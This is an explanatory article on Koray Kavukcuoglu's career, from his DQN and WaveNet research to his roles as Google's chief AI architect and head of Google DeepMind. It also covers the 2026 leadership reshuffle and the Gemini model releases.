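# Koray Kavukcuoglu and the Post of Chief AI Architect at Google

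## Who is Koray Kavukcuoglu, and what did he build before 2025?

Koray Kavukcuoglu is a Turkish computer scientist who runs Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. As of December 2026, he has been chief AI architect of Google since June 2025 and senior vice president of Google DeepMind since August 2026. He reports in both roles to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet.

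Google DeepMind began as DeepMind, a London start-up that Demis Hassabis co-founded in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for around $500 million, according to Albergotti (2025), in the Semafor article *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*. (The article elsewhere mistakenly dates the purchase to 2010.) In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its research teams, to form Google DeepMind. The laboratory is best known for Gemini, a family of general-purpose AI models, and Google's consumer app built on those models is also called Gemini. Google trains and runs the models on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), AI chips that it designs itself. Its research, cloud and product teams compete for these chips.

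The laboratory's long-term goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions differ, but a workable one, from T-VINE's August 2026 profile *Turkish AI pioneer Koray Kavukcuoglu takes the helm at Google DeepMind*, is AI that can do a very broad range of intellectual tasks at human level or perhaps beyond it.

### From rockets to neural networks

Kavukcuoglu first trained as an aerospace engineer. He earned a bachelor's degree at Middle East Technical University in Ankara in 1999 and a master's there in 2003. In between, he worked for about four years as a research and development engineer at Roketsan, a Turkish maker of rockets and missiles. These dates come from Cengiz's *Koray Kavukcuoglu*, an admiring press profile that followed his 2025 appointment. He then studied computer science at New York University, earning a second master's in 2005 and a doctorate in 2010. Along the way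 he interned at Siemens, at NEC's American laboratories and, in the summer of 2010, at Google.

He did his doctoral work in the group of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. He worked on how computers could recognise objects in pictures. Engineers had usually designed the first stage by hand, choosing which edges and textures the program should look for. LeCun's group wanted the program to learn those features, preferably from unlabelled pictures.

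*Learning Convolutional Feature Hierarchies for Visual Recognition* (2010), by Kavukcuoglu, Sermanet and colleagues, addressed a defect in the methods then in use, which learned features from small image patches separately. When those features were applied across a whole image, where patches overlap, they described the same thing many times over. Training on large windows instead reduced this redundancy. Kavukcuoglu is the first of the six authors and LeCun the last. The preference for raw data over hand-made features also appears in the two later works that made Kavukcuoglu's name.

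After working at NEC Laboratories America, he joined DeepMind in 2012, probably late in the year, while it was still independent. Albergotti, Cengiz and T-VINE all give 2012, as does 财联社's *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026), a Chinese newswire report of 30 November on his latest interview as head of the laboratory. In Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, from August 2026, Pichai wrote of "13 years", which would suggest 2013, but he was probably counting whole years. Someone who started in the last months of 2012 would have completed thirteen years by August 2026, but not fourteen. Hassabis's message in the same piece has "over 13 years", which is consistent with a late 2012 start.

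He joined as a researcher and founded the company's deep learning team. Pichai's message credits him with leading the way on two breakthroughs, DQN and WaveNet. Readers can check what these were, and his place in them, in the original papers.

### DQN: learning Atari games from the screen

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Before 2013, most of the field's successes with images or sound depended on features that researchers had designed by hand. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced a program, the deep Q-network (DQN), that learned without them. It received only the screen of an Atari 2600 video game, the changes in the score, a signal when the game ended and the list of possible actions. Kavukcuoglu is the second of the paper's seven authors, after Volodymyr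 Mnih.

The network estimates a quantity written Q(s, a): the total future reward a player can expect after taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible from then on. Rewards that come later count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ, a little below 1. A player with a correct table of Q-values would need no further strategy and could just pick the action with the highest number. The difficulty is getting the numbers right, and for that DQN relies on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. The value of a move should equal the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of the best move available afterwards. After a move that brings reward r and leads to a new situation s′, the training target is therefore

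r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

with the maximum taken over all the actions a′ open to the player in s′.

Suppose the ball in Breakout knocks out a brick. The reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the network's estimate for the best next action is 5, so the target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. If the network's estimate for the move just made was 5.2, that was 0.75 too low, and training adjusts the weights slightly to bring it closer to 5.95. If that move ended the game, there is no later reward to count, so the target is just 1.

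One worry is that half of the target is the network's own guess. Earlier researchers had shown that errors in this kind of learning could grow uncontrollably when a neural network supplied the guesses, and most of the field had turned to simpler linear methods with better guarantees. Another problem is that successive frames of a game are nearly identical. The program's habits also shape the data it learns from, since a program that currently prefers to go left sees mostly the left side of the screen.

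Mnih and colleagues dealt with this by using experience replay, a technique from the early 1990s. DQN stored its last million frames of play and trained on random samples of 32 moves, which mixed old situations with new ones and used each more than once. The researchers had no proof that learning would stay stable, but it did in their experiments.

They tested the program on seven games with one network design and one learning procedure. They changed only one setting, and only for Space Invaders. The program normally looked at every fourth frame, which made the lasers in that game invisible because of the rate at which they blinked. The table gives average scores, and its third column shows the better of two earlier learning methods, both of which used hand-made features.

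| Game | Random play | Best earlier method | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the expert on Breakout, Enduro and Pong. Mnih and colleagues also called its Beam Rider result close to human, which is generous, because its score was only a little over halfway from random play to the expert's. On Seaquest it was about 6% of the way. They attributed the weak results to those games requiring a strategy over long stretches of time. The human scores also deserve some caution because they are one expert's medians after about two hours with each game.

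Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues published a larger version of the work in *Nature* in February 2015, titled *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. It added a second safeguard against runaway learning. The program now took its training targets from a frozen copy of the network, which it refreshed only periodically, so the targets no longer changed with every update. Across 49 games, DQN beat the best existing reinforcement learning methods on 43. On 29 it scored more than 75% as high as a professional games tester, again measured from random play, which was the paper's threshold for "human-level". DQN fell short of that threshold on the other 20 games, and Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long planning, was among its worst.

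In Breakout, the program found the expert's trick of digging a tunnel at the side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. In *From Pixels to Actions*, Google's account for a general audience, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported that performance fell severely without experience replay. They also imagined that such work might let a user ask Google's app to "plan me a great backpacking trip through Europe".

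Kavukcuoglu is second of 19 authors on the *Nature* paper and is listed as an equal contributor with Mnih and David Silver. The paper's contributions statement names four people who developed and tested the algorithms and four who managed the project, and Kavukcuoglu is the only person in both groups.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that a successor to DQN had succeeded on 57 Atari games by 2020. Some DQN authors later worked on Gemini. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first models of that name, lists Silver as a co-lead for fine-tuning and Ioannis Antonoglou as a co-lead for reinforcement learning techniques.

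### WaveNet: speech one sample at a time

*WaveNet* (van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues, September 2016) describes a neural network that generates the sound waveform itself. Most speech synthesisers at the time either stitched together recorded fragments of a human voice or used a statistical model to produce a compact description of the sound, which another program turned into audio.

WaveNet generates speech as a list of numbers, called samples, with at least 16,000 for every second of audio. It predicts each sample from the ones before it, picks a value, adds it to the list and repeats. The probability of a whole recording is the product of the probabilities of its samples, each conditional on all earlier ones. Language models that write text one word or word-piece at a time use the same formula.

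An audio sample normally takes one of 65,536 values, too many for the network to assign a probability to each. So van den Oord and colleagues reduced these to 256 levels, with finer steps for quiet sounds than for loud ones. A sample at 1% of full loudness is about 23% of the way up the new scale. They found that speech converted this way sounded very similar to the original.

The harder problem was memory, because the network must take in thousands of earlier samples to pronounce a syllable properly. In an ordinary stack where each layer combines two neighbouring points, each new layer extends the reach by one sample, so ten layers cover only 11. WaveNet uses dilated convolutions, which skip samples. The first layer combines neighbouring points, the second combines points two steps apart, the third four, and so on up to 512. The reach roughly doubles with every layer, so ten layers cover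 1,024 samples for about the same computation. WaveNet then repeats this block of layers several times. The layers use only earlier samples, because later ones don't exist yet when the network is generating sound.

During training, the network can make all its predictions in parallel because the whole recording already exists. But it has to generate new audio one sample at a time, which is the method's main practical drawback.

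For the main test, van den Oord and colleagues trained WaveNet on the recordings used to build Google's own speech systems, 24.6 hours of American English and 34.8 hours of Mandarin. For comparison, they built one synthesiser of each older type from the same data. Listeners rated how natural each sample sounded, from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

| | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical synthesiser | 3.67 | 3.79 |
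| Stitched fragments | 3.86 | 3.47 |
| WaveNet | 4.21 | 4.08 |
| Recorded human speech | 4.55 | 4.21 |

WaveNet closed about half of the gap between the best rival system and a human voice in English, and more than two thirds of it in Mandarin. The remaining gap in Mandarin was 0.13 points, which is small given that each of the two scores had a margin of error of 0.07 to 0.09.

The winning version of WaveNet relied on separate models for the pitch and length of each sound. It could use only the previous 240 milliseconds of audio, too little to follow a sentence's intonation, and without this help it sometimes stressed the wrong words. When van den Oord and colleagues left out the text, WaveNet produced fluent babble that resembled human language, including breathing and mouth noises. Its piano music was often pleasant from moment to moment but did not keep a consistent style.

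Other researchers soon built on the design. By 2017, one group had adapted it to remove noise from speech, according to the survey *Recent Advances in Deep Learning* (2018). *Conditioning Deep Generative Raw Audio Models for Structured Automatic Music* (2018) addressed how to give music made from raw audio a longer structure.

Kavukcuoglu is listed last among WaveNet's nine authors, a place that in machine learning usually goes to the senior person, who guides the work and does less of the daily building. Pichai's word "led" therefore covers two rather different roles, since Kavukcuoglu helped write and test the DQN algorithm, but his position on the WaveNet paper suggests he was a supervisor. Google's biography, *Koray Kavukcuoglu*, more carefully credits both breakthroughs to his team.

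### From research to running research

An older biography, preserved in Aging Analytics' *Koray Kavukcuoglu*, says he went from research scientist to leader of the deep learning team to vice president of research. He kept publishing, increasingly as a senior author among many. For example, he is the second-to-last author on DeepMind's paper about the large language model Gopher, published in December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared. By 2022, when the Royal Academy of Engineering in London elected him a fellow, he was vice president of research and technology.

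The merger of April 2023 gave Kavukcuoglu more responsibility. In a note to staff, *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) wrote that Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior researcher from the Google side, would join the research leadership and report to Kavukcuoglu. Kavukcuoglu would also lead a new Scientific Board, with members from across the merged organisations, to oversee the progress and direction of the laboratory's research. Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu, Ghahramani, Jeff Dean of Google and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg would choose the board's members.

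This did not yet put him in charge of Google's main model. In a message the same day (Pichai and Hassabis, *Google DeepMind*), Pichai made Dean chief scientist and asked him to lead the most important technical projects, beginning with "a series of powerful, multimodal AI models", which became Gemini.

Kavukcuoglu then rose to chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, under Hassabis. He already held that title in June 2025, when Albergotti reported his appointment as chief AI architect.

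By then he had spent more years managing research than mainly doing it. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Koray Kavukcuoglu FREng*, the citation for his fellowship, praises both his deep technical knowledge and "the managerial skills needed to run a large and very successful research organisation".

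## What is the chief AI architect's job, and why did Google create it?

On 11 June 2025, Pichai told Google's leaders in a memo that Kavukcuoglu would become chief AI architect, a new post with the rank of senior vice president. He would report directly to Pichai in that role and stay on as chief technology officer (CTO) of Google DeepMind, where he would still report to Hassabis. Albergotti broke the news that day, and Babu and Cai of Reuters, who also saw the memo, described both reporting lines.

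Pichai wanted him to get Google's models into its products faster, with "more seamless integration, faster iteration, and greater efficiency". Neither news report mentions any product team that would move under him. The managers of Search and Cloud presumably kept reporting to their existing bosses, so Kavukcuoglu would have to rely on persuasion, his early knowledge of coming models and his access to Pichai.

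The job came with a move from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) dates the move to 2025, while *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, dates it to 2026. The Financial Times also gives 2025, which fits the memo better.

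### Models ahead of products

Pichai wrote in the memo that Google had to make sure its products were "evolving just as quickly as our models". By then the Gemini models led on some key benchmarks, but Albergotti judged that product development had not kept up. Google had few recent hits like NotebookLM, which turns text into a podcast-like show.

Some lag is unavoidable because nobody can build a product on an ability that no model has yet, but bad planning can make it worse. Suppose a team needs six months to build a feature and a better model arrives every three months. A feature designed for today's model will be two generations behind when it comes out. The team would do better to design for the model it expects to have in six months, and it needs someone from the laboratory to tell it what to expect.

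The new post formalized work Kavukcuoglu was already doing. In the months before his appointment, he briefed people around Google on where the models' capabilities were likely to lead and worked with product leaders on ways to use them.

Google also had commercial reasons to hurry. Babu and Cai reported that investors wanted to see returns on Alphabet's capital spending, which the company expected to reach $75 billion in 2025, much of it for AI. OpenAI had built ChatGPT on an architecture that Google's researchers pioneered, and some early adopters were now using ChatGPT instead of Google Search. Google could not rebuild Search quickly, because most users still liked the familiar page of links.

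Pichai had tried to bring research and products closer together before, starting with the Gemini app. In October 2024, the app's team under Sissie Hsiao joined Google DeepMind, as Pichai told employees in *The AI opportunity* (2024). He expected new models to reach the app faster and feedback to flow more easily between the two groups. He also hoped for more efficient post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

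On 2 April 2025, Josh Woodward, who ran Google Labs and had overseen the launch of NotebookLM, replaced Hsiao as head of the app. Albergotti (2025), in *Google Gemini is shaking up its AI leadership ranks*, linked the change to a shift in the AI race from models to the products around them. Both steps dealt with a single app, which by then sat inside the laboratory. The architect's post was also meant for Search, Cloud and most of Google's other products, which sat outside it.

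### Dividing up the chips

Part of the job is to keep the laboratory in touch with the rest of the company. Stephen Morris of the Financial Times interviewed Kavukcuoglu in November 2026, and the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan ran the piece in Arabic. Morris reported that the post helps Kavukcuoglu coordinate with the chip design, cloud computing and core product teams, and lets him help settle disputes over scarce resources, especially TPUs.

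These disputes are hard to avoid because a TPU that is training the next Gemini model cannot also answer a question in Search or run a program for a Cloud customer. Google has spent heavily on more capacity without catching up with demand. By July 2026, Google expected capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion for the year, according to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger..."* (2026).

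On Alphabet's July earnings call, Pichai said that Google first sets aside the computing capacity it needs to stay at the frontier of AGI development, then supplies Cloud and core products such as Search and YouTube (Alphabet, 2026). Within Cloud, Google favours customers who use its models and services over those who want only the chips. For the latter, it increasingly looks for ways to install TPUs in their own data centres. Google also planned to rent capacity from other companies for a time, which would somewhat reduce Cloud's profit margin.

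Pichai has set the broad order of priority, and Kavukcuoglu probably has the most say over cases it leaves open, such as how much computing power the next training run really needs. He is hardly neutral, since he also represents the laboratory whose work comes first. He said in the interview that teams would inevitably compete for computing power and budgets, but that this was not a zero-sum game because each team's work feeds into the others'. That is reasonable over several years, since Google can buy more chips if a better model brings in more Cloud revenue, but in any given week the supply of chips is fixed.

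The post evidently did not end the quarrels in its first year. One of Cai's sources said in August 2026 that senior Cloud leaders expected Kavukcuoglu's promotion that month to ease their tensions with Google DeepMind over TPUs. Cloud already knew Kavukcuoglu well. Cai, again citing one source, reported that he, rather than Hassabis, had been the laboratory's main contact with Cloud even before he left London.

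### Gemini 3, from model to product

The clearest example of what Pichai had asked for came five months after the memo, on 18 November 2025, when Google launched Gemini 3. Kavukcuoglu signed the launch blog post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025), with both of his titles.

Google released a preview of the main model, Gemini 3 Pro, to the public, developers and businesses on the same day. Everyone could use it in the Gemini app, and paying subscribers also got it in AI Mode, the part of Search that answers questions in conversation. Developers could use it through Google's programming tools and outside products such as Cursor and GitHub, and businesses through Google Cloud. Pichai wrote that Google had never before put a new Gemini model into Search on day one. Earlier versions had taken weeks or months to reach Google's most popular products,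 according to Cai's Reuters report on the launch.

Product teams had also built new features around what the model could do. In AI Mode, Gemini 3 could write a small interactive tool or simulation on the spot to answer a question. Gemini Agent, for subscribers to the most expensive plan, could sort an inbox or help to book local services. Antigravity, for programmers, let AI agents work directly in the code editor, the command line and the browser. Such features take time to build, so the teams must have known roughly what the model would be able to do well before the launch. Kavukcuoglu's briefings were supposed to give this kind of early notice.

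At the press briefing, Kavukcuoglu said that Gemini had set a new pace in releasing models and in "getting it to people faster than ever before". In Search, this was true only for paying subscribers, who got the new model in AI Mode on the first day. The post included no promise of the model for AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, which had 2 billion monthly users. Google also held back Deep Think, a slower and stronger mode of the model, for further safety testing.

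The model was strong. It took first place on LMArena, where people vote between competing models' answers, with a score of 1,501. It scored 91.9% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and 37.5% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic fields. Google claimed top scores on both tests. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults, Google reported 76.2% and said only that this greatly outperformed its previous model. In hindsight, that narrower claim looks like an early sign of trouble in coding.

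### The lead and its loss

Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reported that Google's Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals and led OpenAI to declare a "code red", an internal emergency, in late 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI soon released stronger models, and Google fell behind again, most clearly in coding.

Google's answer was to be Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it presented in May 2026 and promised to ship the following month. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and the model was still not out in August, when Nolan counted three missed deadlines. Cai's sources put the delay at two months and said internal tests had shown the model lagging in areas such as coding. By then Google's strongest released model was the smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that it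 ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, put Google about six months behind the frontier in coding.

Google did not really dispute this. On the July call, Pichai said that Google needed to improve at coding and that competing at the next frontier would take a much larger base model, which Google was then training as Gemini 4.

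The products did better. The Gemini app had more than 450 million monthly users in July 2025, according to Google's *Q2 earnings call*, and 650 million at the Gemini 3 launch in November. The Decoder reported 750 million for February 2026. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) announced that the app had reached 950 million by July 2026 and that its daily users had tripled in a year. Monthly users had slightly more than doubled since July 2025. If the two figures cover the same twelve months, the share of monthly users who opened the app on a given day rose by about 40%, which means people were also using it more often.

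Pichai said an answer in AI Mode cost Google less that quarter than at any time since the feature's launch, even though the models behind it had improved.

### More power than the memo described

During the same year, Kavukcuoglu became much more than a link between the laboratory and the product teams. Cai interviewed seven people who knew about Gemini's development, all of them anonymous, and stated how many supported each finding. These are the ones that bear on his influence and on Google's lag:

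| Finding | Sources |
|---|---|
| Kavukcuoglu took over model development more than a year before August 2026 | 5 |
| After his appointment as architect, he became the central figure in Gemini's direction while some other Google DeepMind leaders lost influence | 4 |
| Bureaucracy made Google slower than its rivals to release models | 4 |
| Hassabis reduced his part in managing Gemini soon after the project got going in 2023 | 2 |
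| Chip shortages and disagreements among Gemini's many leaders left coding short of resources | 2 |
| Some leaders in London lost influence over Gemini's technical direction | 1 |
| Kavukcuoglu had the backing of Sergey Brin | 1 |

Brin, Google's co-founder, holds no executive title but is heavily involved in the work on Gemini. When asked at an event in June 2026 how he divided the work with Kavukcuoglu and Hassabis, Brin said he would "poke and prod", The Straits Times reported. "But Koray actually organizes the groups and has them deliver stuff," he added.

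Other reporting supports this. Two people told Albergotti that Hassabis had been handing over Gemini and the consumer AI strategy to Kavukcuoglu, as part of a withdrawal that had been developing for at least a year. The Information wrote in August 2026 that Kavukcuoglu had really been running the laboratory from day to day. Some of these outlets may have shared sources, but Hassabis said much the same in his August message to staff (in Pichai and Hassabis), writing that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while".

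Whether the architect's post gave him this power is less clear. "More than a year" before August 2026 means the summer of 2025 at the latest, so he took charge of model development around the time of his appointment, perhaps earlier. Hassabis had begun to step back well before that. The post brought Kavukcuoglu to headquarters and gave him a direct line to Pichai, which must have helped, but Pichai may partly have been giving a title to someone who already had much of the authority.

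### Credit and blame

This makes it hard to say what the post achieved. The app was already growing fast when Kavukcuoglu took the post. Daily requests rose by more than 50% between the first and second quarters of 2025, and he became architect less than three weeks before the second quarter ended. Woodward ran the app, and his team kept adding popular features, such as one that turns photos into videos. Google also spent more on marketing the app, and it controls Android, the world's most widely used mobile operating system. Having the best model seems to have mattered less than one might expect, because the app gained 200 million monthly users between February and July 2026, after Google had lost its lead.

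AI Mode is a similar case. Bringing Gemini into Search was clearly part of the architect's job, and AI Mode grew from 100 million monthly users in July 2025 to more than a billion a year later. But the first figure covers only the United States and India, and Google expanded the feature globally in October 2025, so much of the growth must have come from opening it to more people.

Three engineers at Google DeepMind blamed the delays on the company's failure to prioritize coding. One told Nolan that the mistake went back to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. If Cai's five sources are right, Kavukcuoglu was already overseeing model development by then, or was just taking it over, and he probably bears some of the responsibility. But he would bear it as the person in charge of Gemini, a job the June memo did not mention.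 He also shared the decisions with others, since Brin was pressing for resources for his own priorities and the project's many leaders disagreed among themselves. Four of Cai's sources traced the lag to structural problems that had held Google back before Gemini 3, some of which predate the architect's post.

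## Who took over which duties at Google DeepMind?

Nobody replaced Kavukcuoglu at Google DeepMind in June 2025, because he stayed on as CTO under Hassabis (Reuters, *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development*, 2025). His duties there formally changed on 5 August 2026, when Pichai and Hassabis each sent staff a message about a new division of work. Google published both messages that day.

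### The new posts

Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and stopped running the laboratory day to day. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and he continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu became senior vice president of Google DeepMind and remained chief AI architect. According to Pichai and Hassabis, he now oversees Gemini model development, frontier AI research, and the teams for the Gemini app and for developers.

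| | Before 5 August 2026 | Since 5 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Head of Google DeepMind | Hassabis, as chief executive, reporting to Pichai | Kavukcuoglu, as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai |
| Chair of Google DeepMind | None | Hassabis |
| CTO of Google DeepMind | Kavukcuoglu, reporting to Hassabis | No successor announced |
| Chief AI architect of Google | Kavukcuoglu, reporting to Pichai | Kavukcuoglu, reporting to Pichai |
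| Chief scientist of Alphabet | None | Hassabis |
| Head of Isomorphic Labs | Hassabis | Hassabis |

Hassabis is to advise Kavukcuoglu, Woodward and the laboratory's other leaders, and to work with Pichai on long-term questions about AGI. A Google spokesperson told Cai that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions for Google DeepMind. In an independent company, the chair leads a board that can dismiss the chief executive, but neither message gives Hassabis any such power over Kavukcuoglu.

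In August, some employees wondered whether Google would eventually phase Hassabis out, but it had not done so by November. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, noted that Hassabis was discussing his work on AI governance in both new roles as late as 6 November. Kavukcuoglu told Morris that month that the two still worked very closely together, but acknowledged that Hassabis's priorities had moved away from research on leading language models.

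### Vacancies below him

Google does not appear to have named a new CTO for the laboratory by early December 2026. In his message, Pichai called Kavukcuoglu the "current" CTO and did not mention a successor. Google's biography of Kavukcuoglu still listed him as CTO in June 2026, but a newer page, Google's *Be in the know of what's next*, lists him only as senior vice president and chief AI architect. Perhaps Google has let the post lapse. As CTO he mainly ran model development, which he still does, so a successor might have little to do.

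It is harder to establish who leads the technical work on Gemini under him. When Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash earlier in the year, the project had four co-leads: Jeff Dean, Noam Shazeer, Oriol Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu. They appeared together in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June, and Dean and Vinyals left on the day of the reshuffle. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* that Kavukcuoglu was the only one still at Google. The August messages name no replacements. Hassabis mentioned "the leads" without naming them, and it is unclear whether Google has since given anyone the former co-leads' titles.

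### The departures

Researchers had begun leaving before the reshuffle. In the same week that Shazeer left, John Jumper went to Anthropic. He had shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Two other AlphaFold veterans, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also joined Anthropic.

On 5 August, Pichai told staff that Dean was leaving after 27 years to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, another of Google's most senior engineers. The company's website went live the same day and listed four founders. Pichai had left out Vinyals and Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain, as The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* reported. The company, Discovery Loop, aims to automate the cycle of proposing an experiment, running it, reading the results and trying again, starting with machine learning research. Alphabet has invested in it, and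 Google will supply its computing power for the first year.

A Google spokesperson said that the change of leadership and Dean's departure were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. They may well have had separate causes, since the founders said the idea for Discovery Loop had come together only weeks earlier, whereas Hassabis had been withdrawing from daily management for at least a year. Dean gave a reason for leaving in an interview with the New York Times, cited by Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, saying that outside a public company the team could make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest.

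Employees who spoke to Nolan described more ordinary reasons for the wider exodus. Rivals offered a lot of money, and some were about to go public, which could make early shareholders very rich. People were also tired and frustrated at being behind. One engineer had been working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time". Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) had already reported in July that poor morale was contributing to the delays in model releases, based on conversations with half a dozen current and former employees. At least one person, the safety researcher Alex Turner, left on principle, resigning in June over a contract that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks.

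Google DeepMind was still hiring more researchers and advanced engineers than it lost. But Fortune (2026), using data from the firm Zeki, reported in late August that the laboratory's ratio of hires to departures had fallen from about twelve to one in the spring of 2023 to about two to one by the summer of 2026. The ratio gives a new graduate the same weight as a co-lead of Gemini, so it probably understates the loss of experience.

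### How much independence did the laboratory lose?

Alphabet's shares fell by 4% to 5% on the news. The Information argued that the reaction was overdone, since Kavukcuoglu already ran the laboratory in practice and people inside Google were saying that Dean had become less central to Gemini. Hassabis would remain the laboratory's public face and visionary scientist.

Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu gave staff a similar message at a meeting of the whole laboratory on 6 August. They said that daily work would stay the same and that Kavukcuoglu would remain in charge of Gemini, according to three of Cai's sources. Some of the complaints about Hassabis also suggest that he had little part in Gemini's daily work. An engineer who worked on Gemini told Nolan that he could not remember ever seeing Hassabis walk around the project's part of the office. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London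 office and regularly visited Mountain View.

Many employees were nevertheless upset, partly because the laboratory no longer had a chief executive. Hassabis had held that title, while his successor is one of Google's senior vice presidents. Three engineers told Nolan that the lack of a chief executive meant the parent company was partly absorbing the laboratory. One called it a "small step" in a trend that had been going on for some time. Another said Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis.

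The title alone is weak evidence because Kavukcuoglu reports to the same person as Hassabis did. More concretely, two of Cai's sources said that Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff at the meeting on 6 August that several nontechnical teams would leave Google DeepMind and join Google's corporate structure. Neither source named the teams. A laboratory has less control over its own affairs when its support staff report to someone else, but how much less depends on whether they handle, say, event planning or legal advice.

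A Google spokesperson told Nolan that the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. The spokesperson also denied that power was shifting to Mountain View, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London. But the person with the final say works in Mountain View, which matters more for the balance of power than where most of his deputies work.

The stronger argument for a loss of independence is that Kavukcuoglu is now both chief AI architect and head of the laboratory. Until August, the chief AI architect could ask for something on behalf of Google's products, and the head of the laboratory could say no. Hassabis had sometimes refused requests from Google. Cai recalled an earlier Reuters investigation which found that Hassabis had worked against some projects that could have brought Alphabet new revenue, although his allies at Google denied that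 he neglected the business. Kavukcuoglu may still protect long-term research, but he would have to do so against the interests of his other post.

The Information is therefore probably right about the daily work, and the worried employees have a point about the structure. What happens to research unrelated to Gemini would be a better test than either the daily work or the structure. Three of Cai's sources said that staff under some of the departed leaders had unusual freedom to pursue such research. Google did not immediately say what would happen to those teams or their projects.

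Google and some employees were also in dispute over the laboratory's military work. In May, a group of employees in London had begun campaigning for a union, finally prompted by the Pentagon contract. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. After the reshuffle, employees worried that American managers would be less accommodating in those talks.

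### Written off in August

Two days after the announcement, the research firm SemiAnalysis published the harshest assessment, *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (GCP is Google's cloud business). Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) wrote that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and that its chances of reaching the state of the art again had "dropped to zero". They ranked Gemini eighth or ninth among the leading models.

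They argued that many of the laboratory's best reinforcement learning specialists had left and that Google was selling its rivals the computing power that Gemini needed. They estimated that more than 20% of all TPUs shipped between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 would go directly to Anthropic, in addition to those Anthropic rents through Google Cloud. They concluded that Cloud had won the internal contest for chips.

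Kan and colleagues considered but rejected the argument that a new team starting fresh might have better odds, since the old leadership had clearly not been working. They blamed the failure on Google's slow, bureaucratic and timid culture, which they expected to outlast Dean and Shazeer.

FutureSearch was less absolute but also pessimistic. It reported that Google had apparently scrapped and rebuilt the base model for Gemini 3.5 Pro after the model did poorly at coding. Its central forecast for the general release of Gemini 4 was 15 June 2027, with a range from March 2027 to February 2028. The pessimists still looked right at the start of September, when Fortune (2026) observed that Google had shipped four of its smaller Flash models in 106 days but had not yet released its flagship.

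### Gemini 4

On 30 September, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the first model of the new generation in *Gemini 4 Argon*, and two weeks later he opened it to the public. The flagship arrived eight months before FutureSearch's central date and five months before the start of its range. Kavukcuoglu was the only author of both posts, whereas Pichai and Hassabis had signed the Gemini 3 announcement with him.

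Google had released four Gemini 4 models by 18 November. The table covers the three for which Artificial Analysis, Hill-Smith's benchmarking company, published a detailed assessment at launch. The company's Intelligence Index combines the results of several tests into one score.

| Model | First access for selected users | Wider release | Index score at launch | Standing at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
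| Argon | 30 September | 13 October | 53 (older version of the index) | Level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| Carbon | Late October | 10 November | 59 | First |
| Neon | None | 18 November | 61 | Third |

The fourth model, Hydrogen, came out before Neon and introduced a higher setting for how much effort the model puts into an answer.

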